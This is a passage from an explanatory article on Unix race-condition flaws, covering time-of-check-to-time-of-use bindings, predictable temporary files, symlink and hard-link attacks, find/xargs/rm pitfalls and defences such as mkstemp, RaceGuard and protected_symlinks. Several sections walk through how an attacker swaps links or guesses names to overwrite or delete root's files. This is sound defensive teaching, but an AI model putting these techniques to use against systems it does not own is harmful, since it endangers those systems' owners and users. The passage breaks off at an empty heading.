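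If two users changed their passwords at the same moment, one change could also be lost, because each copy of passwd started from the old file and the last to finish overwrote the other's change. A lock file prevented this, because the second program stopped when it found the file. It would not have stopped an attacker, since the kernel did not enforce the lock and a program could ignore it.

### Two conditions for a race

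Bishop and Dilger looked for what these cases had in common. They call the connection between a name and a file a binding, and this kind of TOCTOU race a binding flaw. An attacker can exploit one only if two conditions hold at the same time.

The programming condition is that the program makes two calls, and the second relies on something the first established. In xterm, open() relies on the result of access(). The environmental condition is that, on the machine where the program runs, someone the program's owner does not trust can change which file the name refers to between the two calls.

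Whether a pair of calls can satisfy the programming condition depends on how each call identifies the file.

| First call uses | Second call uses | Can someone switch the file in between? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a name | a name | yes | access(), then open() |
| a descriptor | a name | yes | examine an open file, then change its permissions by name |
| a name, without opening the file | a descriptor opened earlier | yes | examine a file by name, then write to one that is already open |
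| a name, which it opens | the resulting descriptor | no | open(), then write() |
| a descriptor | the same descriptor | no | examine an open file, then write to it |

The approaches in the last two rows protect only against the file being switched between the calls. They do not protect a program like lpr, which had already opened the wrong file through an old link.

The same program can be dangerous on one machine and harmless on another because the environmental condition may hold on only one of them. binmail made the same two calls wherever it ran, but Alice could exploit them only if she could change entries in the mail directory. Ghory's remark about badly set directory permissions describes the environmental condition for GNU mkdir. An administrator can sometimes remove that condition by correcting the permissions, without changing the program, which is useful when the source code is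 not available. The protection lasts only as long as the permissions stay correct.

### A path is only as trustworthy as every directory in it

To test the environmental condition, Bishop and Dilger divide the machine's users into trusted and untrusted. Trusted users are those who will not change the binding during the interval. Root must count as trusted because it can change any binding, and no path would pass the test if it were untrusted.

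They then define a function w(I, x). Its value is 1 if an untrusted user can change what the name x leads to during the interval I, and 0 if not. For a file f inside a chain of directories d1 to dn, they prove that

w(I, d1/d2/…/dn/f) = w(I, d1) ∨ w(I, d2) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dn) ∨ w(I, f)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the whole path has the value 1 if any part does. The proof goes through the path one name at a time because replacing any directory redirects every name after it.

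An untrusted user who can write to a directory can change which file a name in it refers to. The owner of each directory must therefore be trusted, since an owner can always grant write access later. The directory must not be writable by everyone, or by its group if the group has untrusted members.

Suppose a program running as root checks the file /data/projects/logs/run.txt and then opens it for writing. Root owns the file and every directory in its path, but the "staff" group, which includes Alice, can write to /data/projects.

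| Directory | Who can write to it | Name that it contains | Can Alice change what that name leads to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| / | root | data | no (0) |
| /data | root | projects | no (0) |
| /data/projects | root and the staff group | logs | yes (1) |
| /data/projects/logs | root | run.txt | no (0) |

The result is 0 ∨ 0 ∨ 1 ∨ 0 = 1, so the path is untrustworthy. Alice can rename "logs" and put a symbolic link with that name in its place, and the program would then look for run.txt in a directory of her choice. Checking only the file and its own directory would miss this, because only root can write to either.

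If the administrator set the sticky bit on /data/projects, the path would pass, because Alice could no longer rename "logs", which belongs to root. Bishop and Dilger allow this exception if the next name in the path already exists and belongs to a trusted user.

The rule also covers the path a symbolic link points to. If "logs" were a link to /home/alice/logs, the program would also have to examine every directory on that second path. The check would fail at /home/alice, since Alice owns that directory. In their second proof, Bishop and Dilger state the general principle that a link is as trustworthy as the path it contains.

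The protection needed also depends on what the program will do with the file. If it will replace the contents, the old contents don't matter and only the binding between the name and the file needs protection. If it will read the file, Alice could do damage by editing the text without changing any name, so she must also be unable to write to the file.

The researchers published a library function that carries out these tests. They argue that it does not add another race, even though Alice could change the path while the function runs. Only trusted users can change a path that passes, so Alice cannot make it unsafe afterwards. If she controls a directory along the path, the function finds that directory and rejects the path, whatever she has placed beneath it.

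The rule suits programs that keep their files in system directories, such as a mail server with its queue. It would have been of little use to xterm, because Alice is the untrusted person in that case and she wants to keep her log in a directory she owns. If xterm had applied the rule strictly, it would have refused nearly every file its users asked for.

### What a search of sendmail found

Bishop and Dilger also wrote a tool to find the programming condition in source code. They left the environmental condition to a human analyst, because the same program might run on machines with different permissions. The tool, a Perl prototype, searched each function for two calls with the same file name as an argument. It compared only the text of the arguments, so it missed cases where a programmer stored the name in one variable and then reached it through a second.

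The researchers ran the tool on sendmail 8.6.10, a version from February 1995. They chose sendmail because people had successfully attacked it several times. The tool reported 24 suspicious pairs of calls. After reading the code, the researchers judged that 5 of the pairs met the programming condition.

Most of the 19 false alarms occurred because the tool could not follow the program's logic. In three of them, only one of the calls could ever run. In five others, the same variable held a different file name by the time of the second call. One false alarm came from words that looked like system calls but were part of a message that sendmail printed.

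The most serious of the five real cases involved mail that sendmail delivered to a file instead of a person. sendmail read the file's permissions with stat(), wrote the message and later set the same permissions again with chmod(). Both calls identified the file by name. If Alice could write to the file's directory, she could replace the file between the two calls, and sendmail would apply the original file's permissions to whatever file the name now referred to.

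Bishop and Dilger give the example of a site that sends a copy of root's mail to a log file in a directory that anyone can write to. Anyone may read the log. Alice replaces it with a link to the file of users' encrypted passwords, which only root may read, and sendmail makes that file readable by everyone too. She can then copy the encrypted passwords and try to guess them at leisure.

The other four did less damage or required more unusual circumstances. One could reveal the names of certain files in a private directory, but only if an untrusted user could redirect sendmail's queue directory. Two could make sendmail read from a terminal where it expected a regular file. The last, an access() followed by an open as in xterm, could let an ordinary user supply settings that only an administrator was supposed to define.

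Bishop called the prototype "wildly successful". It found a serious flaw in a program that many people had already examined, using little more than a text search. But this was one program, and nobody knew how many races it contained, so the result does not show how many the tool missed. In an earlier report with the same title, Bishop and Dilger (1995) described five previously undiscovered potential races, but in the published paper they claimed one previously undiscovered flaw. The two numbers are compatible if the larger one counts every case that met the programming condition and the smaller one counts only the case that would matter at most sites.

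Sources disagree about which version of sendmail fixed the flaw. Bishop's report of September 1995 gives 8.6.12, but the 1996 paper gives 8.7. Sendmail's *Release Notes* support 8.7. The entry for that version, dated 16 September 1995, lists better security for mailing to files on systems that have fchmod(), which changes permissions through a descriptor instead of a name. This matches the repair that Bishop and Dilger describe. The entry for 8.6.12, from March 1995, mentions only two unrelated corrections. Bishop may have had in mind 8.6.11, which the notes describe as "more paranoid about writing files". A site that stopped upgrading at 8.6.12 probably still had the flaw.

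### Why no tool can report every race and nothing else

Some of the prototype's mistakes came from its simplicity, and a better program could have avoided them. But no tool that judges source code without running it can detect exploitable races perfectly. Bishop and Dilger derive this limit from Rice's theorem, which is roughly that no single procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies here because some programs contain exploitable races and others do not.

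A simple construction shows the difficulty. Take any program that performs a calculation and touches no files. Add an unsafe access() and open() at the end, on a name that Alice can change. The combined program has a race only if the calculation eventually finishes. A tool that gave the right answer for every such program would also tell us which calculations finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all of them. (Rice's theorem strictly concerns the results that programs compute, and a race depends on the calls they make along the way, so the construction is the safer argument.)

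The limit applies to getting everything right at once. Bishop and Dilger distinguish four kinds of tool:

| Kind of tool | Reports every exploitable race in the program? | Reports only exploitable races? |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | yes | yes |
| Excessive | yes | no |
| Deficient | no | yes |
| Incomplete | no | no |

Excessive and deficient tools are both easy to build, since a tool can report every pair of calls or none. Their own prototype was incomplete, as it both missed races and raised false alarms. The practical question, which the theorem leaves open, is how many false alarms an analyst will tolerate in order to miss fewer races.

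The names /tmp/x and ../tmp/x may lead to the same file or to different ones, depending on the program's current directory. Links also affect which file a name leads to, and they can differ from one machine to the next. Whether a call is a check or a use depends on the program's purpose. A program that lists files calls stat() to display the result, while another makes the same call to decide whether to delete a file.

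Monitoring a program as it runs gives better information, because the tool can check the actual names, links and permissions. Bishop and Dilger propose testing the path at both calls and warning if an untrusted user could have changed it at either moment. This would detect many races that a search of the source code cannot confirm, but only in the parts of the program that ran. A warning would not by itself prevent the attack.

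### Studies from the 1970s had already described the flaw

The type of flaw behind these attacks, time-of-check to time-of-use, was already known. Bishop dates its first identification to 1974 but does not name the publication. It was probably McPhee's *Operating System Integrity in OS/VS2* (1974), which describes types of integrity problem and how IBM dealt with them in a new release of its mainframe operating system.

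Two American research projects then included the flaw in general lists of security problems. The first was RISOS (Research Into Secure Operating Systems) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) published the project's report in April 1976 to help manufacturers and managers understand their systems' weaknesses. It covered seven operating systems, including Multics and TENEX but not Unix. One of its seven classes of flaw was "asynchronous validation/inadequate serialization". Bishop's taxonomy illustrates this class with an example from the report, in which a program checks a file's permissions and then opens it in a separate operation, while another process changes what the name refers to. xterm made the same mistake, which the report had described three years before the release of Version 7 Unix.

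The second project, Protection Analysis, finished in 1978 at the Information Sciences Institute in California. Its researchers wanted to find patterns of error that a computer could search for automatically, and they listed the flaw under "improper change". The flaw could also occur without file names. UC Davis gives the example of the Burroughs B6700, a mainframe on which a program could change a value after the system checked it and before the system used it. The project found previously unknown vulnerabilities, but few people adopted its methods, partly because some steps still needed a human. Almost twenty years later, Bishop and Dilger took up the same aim with a tool for a much narrower class of errors.

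Neither project's list puts the flaw in a single category. Under the Protection Analysis scheme, the UC Davis slides classify the xterm case as improper change at the level of xterm, and as improper indivisibility at the level of the operating system, which allowed another process to act between two calls that should have run without interruption. More abstractly, they describe the fault as a bad choice of initial permissions, because the attacker should not have been able to write to the directory that held the log. On Unix that directory was often the user's own, and it would have been useless without write access.

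## Why were temporary files so often attacked?

Temporary files hold data that a program needs only briefly, such as text on its way from one command to another. Most go in /tmp, where any user can write. A new file there always fails Bishop and Dilger's test of a trustworthy path, because no file has that name yet when the program chooses it.

To attack a program through a shared directory, Alice has to know the file name in time to put a link there, and the program has to create or empty whatever file the name reaches, instead of failing if the name already exists. Programs like this were common for decades. In *fs: symlink restrictions on sticky directories*, a proposal to Linux kernel developers, Cook (2012) pointed to hundreds of examples in the CVE catalogue and said that even this list was probably incomplete.

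### How many links cover a process number?

Two copies of a program must not use the same temporary file, so programmers wanted a different name each time. Many built the name from the process number, which the kernel assigns to each running process. But Unix kernels traditionally assign these numbers in order and start again near the bottom when they reach a limit, which for a long time was 32,768 on Linux. Any user can estimate the current count by starting a process and checking its number.

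Suppose root runs a job at 2:00 every night, and the job creates a file in /tmp called "sh" followed by its process number. Alice starts a process beforehand, and its process number is 12,000. She knows the machine starts one to three processes a second.

| When Alice looks | Possible numbers for root's job | Links she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes before | 12,600 to 13,800 | about 1,200 |
| 1 minute before | 12,060 to 12,180 | about 120 |
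| 10 seconds before | 12,010 to 12,030 | about 20 |
| never | the whole range | about 32,800 |

The number of links needed is the difference between the fastest and slowest likely rates, multiplied by the seconds until the job starts. An attacker can even cover the whole range, since a short program can create tens of thousands of links in seconds.

Modern Linux allows about 4.2 million process numbers, and covering them all at 256 bytes per link would take more than a gigabyte. But the higher limit would not change Alice's estimate of 1,200 links, which depends only on how many processes start while she waits. Random numbers would help more. With 1,200 links and 32,768 equally likely numbers, she would have a 3.7% chance of success each night, but about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in a month.

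### What the sticky bit prevents

The sticky bit on /tmp blocks only one of Alice's options.

| What Alice tries in /tmp | Without the sticky bit | With the sticky bit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or rename root's temporary file | allowed | refused |
| Put a link at a name that nobody is using | allowed | allowed |
| Create a directory that another program expects to create | allowed | allowed |
| Change where her own link points | allowed | allowed |

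A flaw in Solaris 2 shows why /tmp needs the sticky bit. The ps command lists running processes, and Bishop noted that many systems needed a setuid program to do this. An alert on the mailing list Bugtraq (1995) explained that ps opened a temporary file, made root its owner and then renamed it to /tmp/ps_data. Alice could find the temporary name by listing the contents of /tmp, as any user can. If /tmp lacked the sticky bit, she could then replace the file before ps changed its owner.

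Whereas the mkdir flaw gave Alice ownership of root's file, ps could make root the owner of a file that Alice had prepared, which is dangerous if the file is a setuid program. AUSCERT, Australia's computer emergency team, warned in *Incorrect permissions on /tmp may allow root access* (1995) that the race could give an attacker root access and that someone had already published a program to exploit it.

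AUSCERT said the main problem was the missing sticky bit. Two weeks later its American counterpart, CERT, reused most of AUSCERT's text but also blamed ps for keeping a data file in a directory where other users could delete it. The attack needed both the program's mistake and the bad permissions. Setting the bit was the quick fix, but a warning on Bugtraq said the bit could disappear at the next reboot on the many machines that kept /tmp in swap space. Sun Microsystems (1995) announced patches for ps on 14 September, a month after the alert.

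### A shell that wrote where root's process number pointed

tcsh, a shell (a program that reads and runs commands), had the problem in the second row of the table. Shell scripts can use the operator << to feed a block of text to a command as if someone had typed it. tcsh first stored that text in a temporary file. FreeBSD's *tcsh/csh creates insecure temporary file* (2000) explains that tcsh based the file's name on its own process number, so an attacker could overwrite any file that the person running the shell could write to.

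tcsh is not a setuid program, so the attack was most dangerous when root ran it. proton (2000), who reported the flaw, advised administrators to make sure that root had no predictable jobs, such as scheduled ones, that used tcsh with <<. The test in that report used a link that was already in place when the shell opened the file. tcsh wrote over the beginning of root's file and left the rest of the old text after it. Alice therefore had no race to win and only needed a link at the right number.

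FreeBSD corrected its main system on 4 November, within a week of the report. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, lists the flaw in csh, sh and bash as well as tcsh (*CVE-2000-1134*, 2000).

Alice could sometimes run commands as another user, as well as overwrite files. A login script in Red Hat Linux wrote commands to a file in /tmp, again named after the process number, and then ran them. mbeattie (1999), in *Race condition in /etc/profile.d/lang.csh allows trojans*, pointed out that any local user could substitute other commands, which would run with the permissions of the person logging in.

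### Why mktemp() is unsafe

The C library function mktemp() chooses names for temporary files. A program gives it a pattern that ends in several X's. The function replaces the X's, uses lstat() to check that nothing has the resulting name, and returns the name. The program then has to create the file with a separate call to open() or fopen(), both of which follow symbolic links.

Unlike tcsh, a program that uses mktemp() will not pick a name where Alice has already left a link. She has to add the link after mktemp() checks the name and before the program creates the file. The link can lead to an existing file, which the program then empties, or to a file that does not exist yet, which the program then creates. Creating a file can also do harm. On many Unix systems, for example, ordinary users cannot log in while /etc/nologin exists.

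mkstemp() closes the gap by choosing the name and creating the file with exclusive creation, the repair that 8lgm proposed for lpr. If the name is taken, mkstemp() tries another. It returns a file descriptor, so the program does not need to look up the name again. If the program does return to the name later, the sticky bit keeps other users from replacing the file in the meantime.

In December 2000, Kris Kennaway of FreeBSD recommended mkstemp() on Bugtraq, or mkdtemp(), which creates a private directory where a program can safely create files even by careless methods. For programs that had to use mktemp(), Kennaway suggested putting about ten X's in the name template. If each X is replaced by a random letter or digit, ten X's allow about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> names, so Alice could not plant links at a useful share of them in advance. Her attack could still succeed if she learned the name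 after the check.

Cowan, Beattie and colleagues (2001) found in *RaceGuard* that common programs, including the Apache web server, used mktemp() despite the Linux manual's instruction never to do so. They attributed this to portability, since the safe functions did not exist on every system the programs had to run on.

### RaceGuard

Cowan and colleagues worked at WireX, a company that sold a hardened Linux server. Instead of waiting for every program to change, they altered the kernel to recognise the attack:

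1. A process asks about a file name, and the kernel finds that no such file exists. The kernel stores the full path in a small list that belongs to the process.
2. The process later tries to create a file with that name. If the name is still free, the kernel creates the file and removes the path from the list.
3. If something now occupies the name, someone must have put it there in between. The kernel stops the program before it opens the file, and records an alert.

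A link to a file that does not exist needs an extra test, because the link's name can still appear unused. The kernel resolves a listed name twice, once following links and once without following them, and treats any difference between the results as an attack.

The researchers tested RaceGuard on four programs: RCS, rdist, sdiff and shadow-utils. To make the results repeatable, they replaced mktemp() with a version that revealed the chosen name and then paused for 30 seconds. They made all four programs overwrite the wrong file without RaceGuard, but the same attacks failed when it was in use. Making the attacks much easier in this way is reasonable when testing a defence, but because of the pause, the experiment does not measure how often such attacks would succeed on unmodified programs.

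The slowdown was small. Looking up a missing file took 8.8 microseconds instead of 4.3, but programs spend little time doing this. Building the Linux kernel several times, which involves thousands of temporary files, took 10,742 seconds instead of 10,700, an increase of 0.4%. Apache showed no measurable slowdown.

False alarms were the greater worry, since each one would kill a legitimate program. Early versions raised them about the Mozilla browser, a Red Hat start-up script and the version-control program CVS. The researchers fixed these cases and found no others, though the evidence came from at most half a dozen developers' machines over about six weeks.

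RaceGuard's designers accepted some missed attacks to avoid false alarms. Its list holds only seven names, so a script that searches many directories for a command can push out the one that matters. RaceGuard also reacts only to names that were free when the program checked them, so it ignores attacks like the one on xterm, in which the file exists at the time of the check. In proton's test of tcsh, the link was there from the start, so RaceGuard would have had no earlier check that found the name free.

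### The Linux rule on following links

The security developer Solar Designer wrote a different defence, the Openwall patch for Linux, which restricted the links themselves. Cowan and colleagues found it effective in many cases but noted that some programs put temporary files outside /tmp, and that the Courier mail server needed a kind of hard link that the patch blocked.

Linux adopted a version of this idea in 2012 as two settings, protected_symlinks and protected_hardlinks. The Linux kernel's *fs: add link restrictions*, the change that introduced them, applies these tests when a process is about to follow a symbolic link:

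1. If protected_symlinks is off, follow the link.
2. If the process's user ID matches the link's owner, follow it.
3. If the directory that contains the link is not both sticky and writable by everyone, follow it.
4. If the link and the directory have the same owner, follow it.
5. Otherwise, refuse with a "permission denied" error.

The second test normally uses the effective user ID, and root gets no exemption.

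| Process | Link | Owner of the link | Directory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tcsh, run by root | in /tmp | Alice | sticky, writable by everyone, owned by root | refused |
| Alice's editor | in /tmp | Alice | the same | allowed |
| Alice's editor | in /tmp | root | the same | allowed |
| lpr, as root | an old job's link in the spool directory | root | not writable by everyone | allowed |
| a program run by root | in /tmp/alice | Alice | owned by Alice, not sticky | allowed |

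The rule would thus have stopped the attack on tcsh but not the one on lpr, where root owned the link. In the 2012 code, the kernel also applies the tests only to a link at the end of a path, not to one that takes the place of a directory earlier in the path.

protected_hardlinks restricts who can create a hard link. A user must own the file or be able to read and write it, and a user who does not own it cannot link to a setuid program at all. This would have blocked the hard links to the password file in the attacks on xterm and mkdir. It also prevents a trick in which a user keeps a hard link to a setuid program with a known flaw, so that the old version survives after the administrator installs a new one.

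### Sixteen years of objections

The first proposal Cook could find for the symbolic-link rule came in August 1996 from Zygo Blaxell, who had reported the lpr deletion flaw a year earlier. Others proposed it in October 1996, 1997, 2005 and 2010.

Some developers objected that the rule violated POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. Cook replied that POSIX had been written without this situation in mind, and that following a broken specification was not worth the loss of security. Others feared that the rule would break unknown programs. Cook answered that such breakage would be easy to notice and fix, while a hidden race would go unnoticed. He added that nobody had yet found a program that relied on the old behaviour.

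Another objection was that programmers should use mkstemp() or exclusive creation instead. Cook agreed, but pointed out that people kept writing new programs with the same mistake. Developers also disagreed about where the code belonged. Some wanted it in an optional security module and others in the core file-system code, and each group had redirected earlier proposals to the other.

In December 2011 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, disliked the implementation and suggested using the permission bits on links, which Linux otherwise ignores. A link that an ordinary user created in someone else's directory would get restricted permissions. Cook (2011) replied that an attacker could create a link in their own directory and then move it to /tmp, where it would be dangerous but still have unrestricted permissions. The change would also affect shared directories unrelated to /tmp. On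 compatibility, Cook wrote, "Only attackers have ever depended on this behavior".

Cook's argument was stronger for symbolic links than for hard links. The description of the change that Linux accepted says the hard-link rule broke some versions of "at", a program for scheduling jobs, but reports no other disruption in a year and a half of use on Ubuntu.

### Which flaws still appear?

Programmers still give temporary files predictable names. Until a correction in November 2026, fzf, a command-line search tool, built a file name in /tmp from the process number. MITRE's *DEPRECATED: Insecure Temporary File*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, includes this flaw and similar ones in the file managers nnn and Elio. Vulners' *Invoking "go bug" follows symlinks in predictable temporary filenames in cmd/go* describes another in a command for reporting bugs in the Go programming language.

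Lock files have the same weakness. The Python library filelock checked whether the lock file existed and then opened it in a way that emptied it. According to Red Hat, an attacker who could predict the path succeeded within one to three attempts. GitHub explains that the lock gave no protection because the library emptied the file before taking the lock. In one demonstration, the victim lost a trained machine-learning model.

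In other recent cases, the attacker prepares a directory or an ordinary file. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25701* (2026) describes an openSUSE tool, sdbootutil, that backed up data to a directory with a fixed name in /tmp. An attacker could create that directory first and fill it with links to system files. MITRE lists TorchServe, a program for running machine-learning models, which unpacked code into a predictable directory.

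| Program | What Alice prepares | Possible result | Does protected_symlinks stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fzf, nnn, Elio, go bug | a link at a predictable name | overwrites the victim's file | yes, in a sticky /tmp |
| filelock | a link at the lock file's name | empties the victim's file | yes in a sticky /tmp, no in many other shared directories |
| sdbootutil | a directory that contains links | overwrites system files | no |
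| mix, the build tool for Elixir | a directory | runs commands as the developer | no |
| Powerlevel10k, a shell theme | a directory | runs a program as the victim | no |
| TorchServe | a directory | runs code as the service | no |
| MongoDB's Atlas SQL driver | a code library | runs code inside the application | no |
| Apache TomEE, a Java server | a file of saved session data | may run code as the server | no |

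Only the fzf answer, that the Linux setting blocks the overwriting attack, comes directly from the record. The other answers come from applying the rule to each flaw as described. The setting does not block the sdbootutil links because they are in Alice's own directory, where she can leave the sticky bit unset. In the last five rows, there is no link to block, and the program accepts whatever it finds.

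The flaws that the rule misses also tend to be worse. On version 3.1 of the usual severity scale, the flaws it catches in fzf, nnn and Elio score between 4.4 and 5.0 out of 10, while those it misses in Powerlevel10k, the MongoDB driver and TomEE score between 6.7 and 7.8. MITRE retired its "Insecure Temporary File" category in October 2026 because it named the thing affected rather than the mistake.

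mkstemp() or its equivalent does not help if the program then uses a different name. LZ4 Java, a compression library, created a temporary file exclusively, removed the ending from its name, and wrote a code library to the resulting path without exclusive creation. Another user could put a file at the second name or replace it before the program loaded it. The LZ4 record, from October 2026, notes that some hardened systems would refuse to load the library instead. Linux now has two more settings, protected_regular and protected_fifos, which extend the idea behind protected_symlinks to ordinary files and named pipes.

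Hard links, too, still get past programs that check only for symbolic links. MITRE's *UNIX Symbolic Link (Symlink) Following* lists a September 2026 flaw in the language-processing library NLTK, whose downloader refused a symbolic link but wrote through a hard link in the same place. With protected_hardlinks on, Alice could not create such a link to a file she had no right to change. Other kinds of Unix have none of these settings. MITRE's *Insecure Temporary File* lists an October 2026 flaw in a Hitachi disk driver for IBM's AIX, which attackers would be expected to exploit with a link attack.

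### A private /tmp

All the attacks in the table work only if Alice can put something where the program will look. In a 1998 message about another temporary-file race, Joel Eriksson argued that the best fix would be to give every user a private temporary directory, because programmers kept repeating the same mistakes.

Linux can now do this for each service. systemd, which starts background services on most Linux distributions, has an option called PrivateTmp that creates a new directory other users cannot enter and makes it appear as /tmp to that service alone. The service can keep using a predictable name such as /tmp/data, but a link that Alice puts at /tmp/data is in a different directory. However, programs outside the service can no longer exchange files with it through /tmp.

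PrivateTmp does not cover commands that people run themselves, such as fzf or mix. Users can instead set TMPDIR to a directory that nobody else can enter, as the mix record recommends. This protects only programs that read the variable. fzf did, but sdbootutil wrote to a fixed path in /tmp. The mix record also notes that macOS and Windows, which give each user a separate temporary directory by default, are not normally affected.

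## What goes wrong when a script runs commands on file names it finds?

Programs often leave temporary files behind, so many systems delete old ones on a schedule. One traditional way is a nightly job in which find searches a directory for files that meet some condition, such as not having changed for ten days, and rm deletes them. Neither command is setuid, but both have root's authority because the scheduler starts them as root. The files they handle can belong to anyone.

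*Security Considerations for find*, in the manual for GNU find, the version on most Linux systems, treats the command line as trusted and the contents of the file system, which other people can change, as untrusted. The find command should produce a correct list of files from those contents. But the list contains path names, and a name that was correct when find produced it may refer to a different file by the time a command such as rm uses it.

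### The gap between find and rm

The -exec option makes find start another program and give it the path of each matching file. GNU's *Race Conditions with -exec* describes a command meant to delete /tmp/umsp/passwd. Suppose Alice owns the directory /tmp/umsp and has given the file an old date so that the nightly job selects it.

| Moment | Who acts | What happens | What /tmp/umsp/passwd leads to |
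|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find, as root | examines the file and starts rm with its full path | Alice's file |
| 2 | Alice | renames umsp and puts a link to /etc in its place | the system's password file |
| 3 | rm, as root | resolves the path and deletes the file | the system's password file |

rm receives only text, so it cannot tell that find examined a different file. Neither the sticky bit on /tmp nor protected_symlinks prevents the swap, since Alice owns umsp and her link is not at the end of the path.

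This is the same kind of race as the one in xterm, except that one program makes the check and another acts on it. Bishop and Dilger's search tool, which looked for pairs of calls within a single function, could not have found it.

In a Bugtraq discussion of the problem in May 1996, one administrator thought the job was safe because find does not follow symbolic links. In *Things NOT to put in root's crontab*, der Mouse (1996) replied that the link appears only after find has checked the file and before rm acts on it. Guenther (1996), under the same title, suggested that find should enter the file's directory and pass only the last part of the name to the program it runs.

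### What -execdir and -delete change

GNU find now offers this as -execdir. It starts rm in the directory that contains the file and passes it the name ./passwd. If Alice renames umsp and puts a link in its place, rm is still working in the original directory and deletes her own file. GNU could not repair -exec this way, because POSIX requires the command to start in the directory where the user started find.

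find must also reach the right directory itself. GNU's *Changing the Current Working Directory* describes an attacker who replaces a subdirectory with a link after find has decided to search it, but before find enters it. find has a check against this, which also protects commands that it starts with -execdir.

With the -delete action, find removes the file itself instead of starting rm. It does this from the directory that contains the file, so -delete gives the same protection as -execdir.

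-execdir has its own risk because it runs programs in directories that other people may control. If the administrator's command search path includes the current directory, Alice could leave a program called rm there for root to run. GNU find therefore refuses to use -execdir with such a search path.

Neither action guarantees that the last part of the name still refers to the file find examined. This matters little for deletion, since removing a symbolic link doesn't affect its target. But if the job used -execdir to run chmod, Alice could replace her file with a link after find examined it, and chmod would follow the link and change the target's permissions.

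An administrator can also delete the wrong files with -delete when no attacker is involved. According to its manual page, GNU *find* evaluates conditions and actions from left to right. If -delete comes before the test for old files, *find* deletes new ones too.

Even deleting the right file can be dangerous if another program depends on it. *Good things come to those who wait* (2026), an advisory from the security company Qualys, describes a case in Ubuntu. Once a day, a root program called systemd-tmpfiles deletes anything in /tmp that nobody has used for 30 days, or 10 days in Ubuntu versions after 24.04. Another privileged program, snap-confine, prepares the restricted environments in which some applications run. It kept a root-owned working directory in each application's private /tmp, and systemd-tmpfiles deleted that directory if it went unused for long enough. A user could then create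 a directory with the same name and control files that snap-confine trusted. Qualys used this to gain root privileges on a standard installation. The attack also involved a race against snap-confine, but systemd-tmpfiles had deleted the directory in accordance with the administrator's settings.

### File names that turn into arguments

Some failures happen without a race, because rm receives the wrong names from the start. Starting rm separately for every file is slow, so scripts often send find's output to xargs, which passes many names to a single rm command. By default, xargs splits its input at spaces and newlines, but Unix allows both in file names.

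proton explained in 1996 how a directory whose name is a single space could exploit this. Suppose Alice creates one in /tmp and builds the directories home and bob inside it, with a file called notes at the bottom. She owns all of them. When find prints the file's full path, the result is "/tmp/ /home/bob/notes", with a space in the middle.

| How the script passes the names | What xargs reads | What rm -f does as root |
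|---|---|---|
| find -print and plain xargs | two names, /tmp/ and /home/bob/notes | refuses to delete the directory /tmp, but deletes Bob's notes |
| find -print0 and xargs -0 | one name, "/tmp/ /home/bob/notes" | deletes Alice's file |

With -print0, find ends each name with a null byte, and -0 makes xargs split its input only at those bytes. A Unix file name cannot contain a null byte, so Alice cannot insert a false ending. If the script had used rm -r, which also deletes directories, plain xargs would have caused it to delete everything in /tmp as well.

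Splitting only at newlines would save Bob's notes here, but Alice could put a newline in the directory's name instead of a space. *security problems with find xargs rm*, an online explanation of these mistakes, quotes the GNU manual's warning that xargs is insecure without -0 if an attacker can choose file names. It also suggests replacing xargs with -exec or -execdir. Using -0, -exec or -execdir keeps each name in one piece, but only -execdir also deals with the race. xargs can make the race easier for Alice to win, because it collects many names before starting rm, which gives her more time to change a directory.

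Most Unix commands treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, so a file's name can also change what a command does. If a script enters /tmp and runs "rm *", the shell replaces the asterisk with the bare names of the files there, and a file called -r makes rm delete directories too. The full paths that "find /tmp" prints begin with a slash, so they can't be mistaken for options, but plain xargs can split "/tmp/old -r" into a file name and an option.

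proton's message mentions two defences. A script can put "./" in front of each name, as -execdir does automatically, or put "--" before the list to mark the end of the options. Neither replaces null separators. In proton's example the command already included "--", which made no difference because /home/bob/notes is a valid file name, not an option.

### Recursive deletion repeats the lookup

To delete a directory and everything below it, a program has to list the directory's entries and do the same in each subdirectory. If it looks up the full path again at each step, a user who owns one of the directories can redirect the program.

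Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, had this flaw in its standard library. The function remove_dir_all was supposed to remove symbolic links without following them. DeepSource quotes Rust's developers as explaining that the function first checked whether the name belonged to a link and then deleted the directory in a separate step, instead of telling the operating system not to follow links. Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2022-21658)* (2022) warned that an attacker could make a privileged program delete files the attacker could not otherwise delete.

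According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-21658* (2022), the flaw affected every version of Rust from 1.0.0 to 1.58.0. Version 1.58.1 fixed it on most systems, but macOS before 10.10 and the Redox operating system lacked the system calls needed for the fix. Rust's memory protections did not prevent the flaw, because the compiler cannot detect when a path name starts referring to a different file.

A similar mistake turned up in 2025 in uutils, a Rust rewrite of GNU's basic commands, including cp, mv and rm. Ubuntu planned to use it by default in version 25.10 and asked Qualys to examine it first. Every night, a root script on Ubuntu used find and rm to remove old crash reports from /var/crash, a sticky directory where every user could write. Qualys tried the new rm in the same kind of command.

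The script avoided several of the dangers described above. It considered only directories directly inside /var/crash, and Alice could not replace /var/crash itself. It also put "--" before each name. If Alice had swapped her own directory for a link before rm started, a correct rm would have removed only the link.

The new rm reintroduced the race deeper in the directory tree. To delete /var/crash/base, it opened that directory, then /var/crash/base/parent, then /var/crash/base/parent/ppp, using the full path each time. Alice, who had chosen the name "ppp", could replace "parent" with a symlink to /etc after rm opened it but before rm opened "ppp". rm would then delete /etc/ppp. Qualys confirmed this on Ubuntu 25.10, which still included the vulnerable rm but did not use it by default.

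Qualys first reported the flaw in the uutils version of rm as a way to destroy files, but later realised that it could give an attacker root access, for example by letting them delete snap-confine's working directory immediately instead of waiting 10 or 30 days. Ubuntu switched rm back to the GNU version before the release, and the uutils developers later changed their program to open each subdirectory relative to the one it already had open.

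### An audit of the rewritten commands

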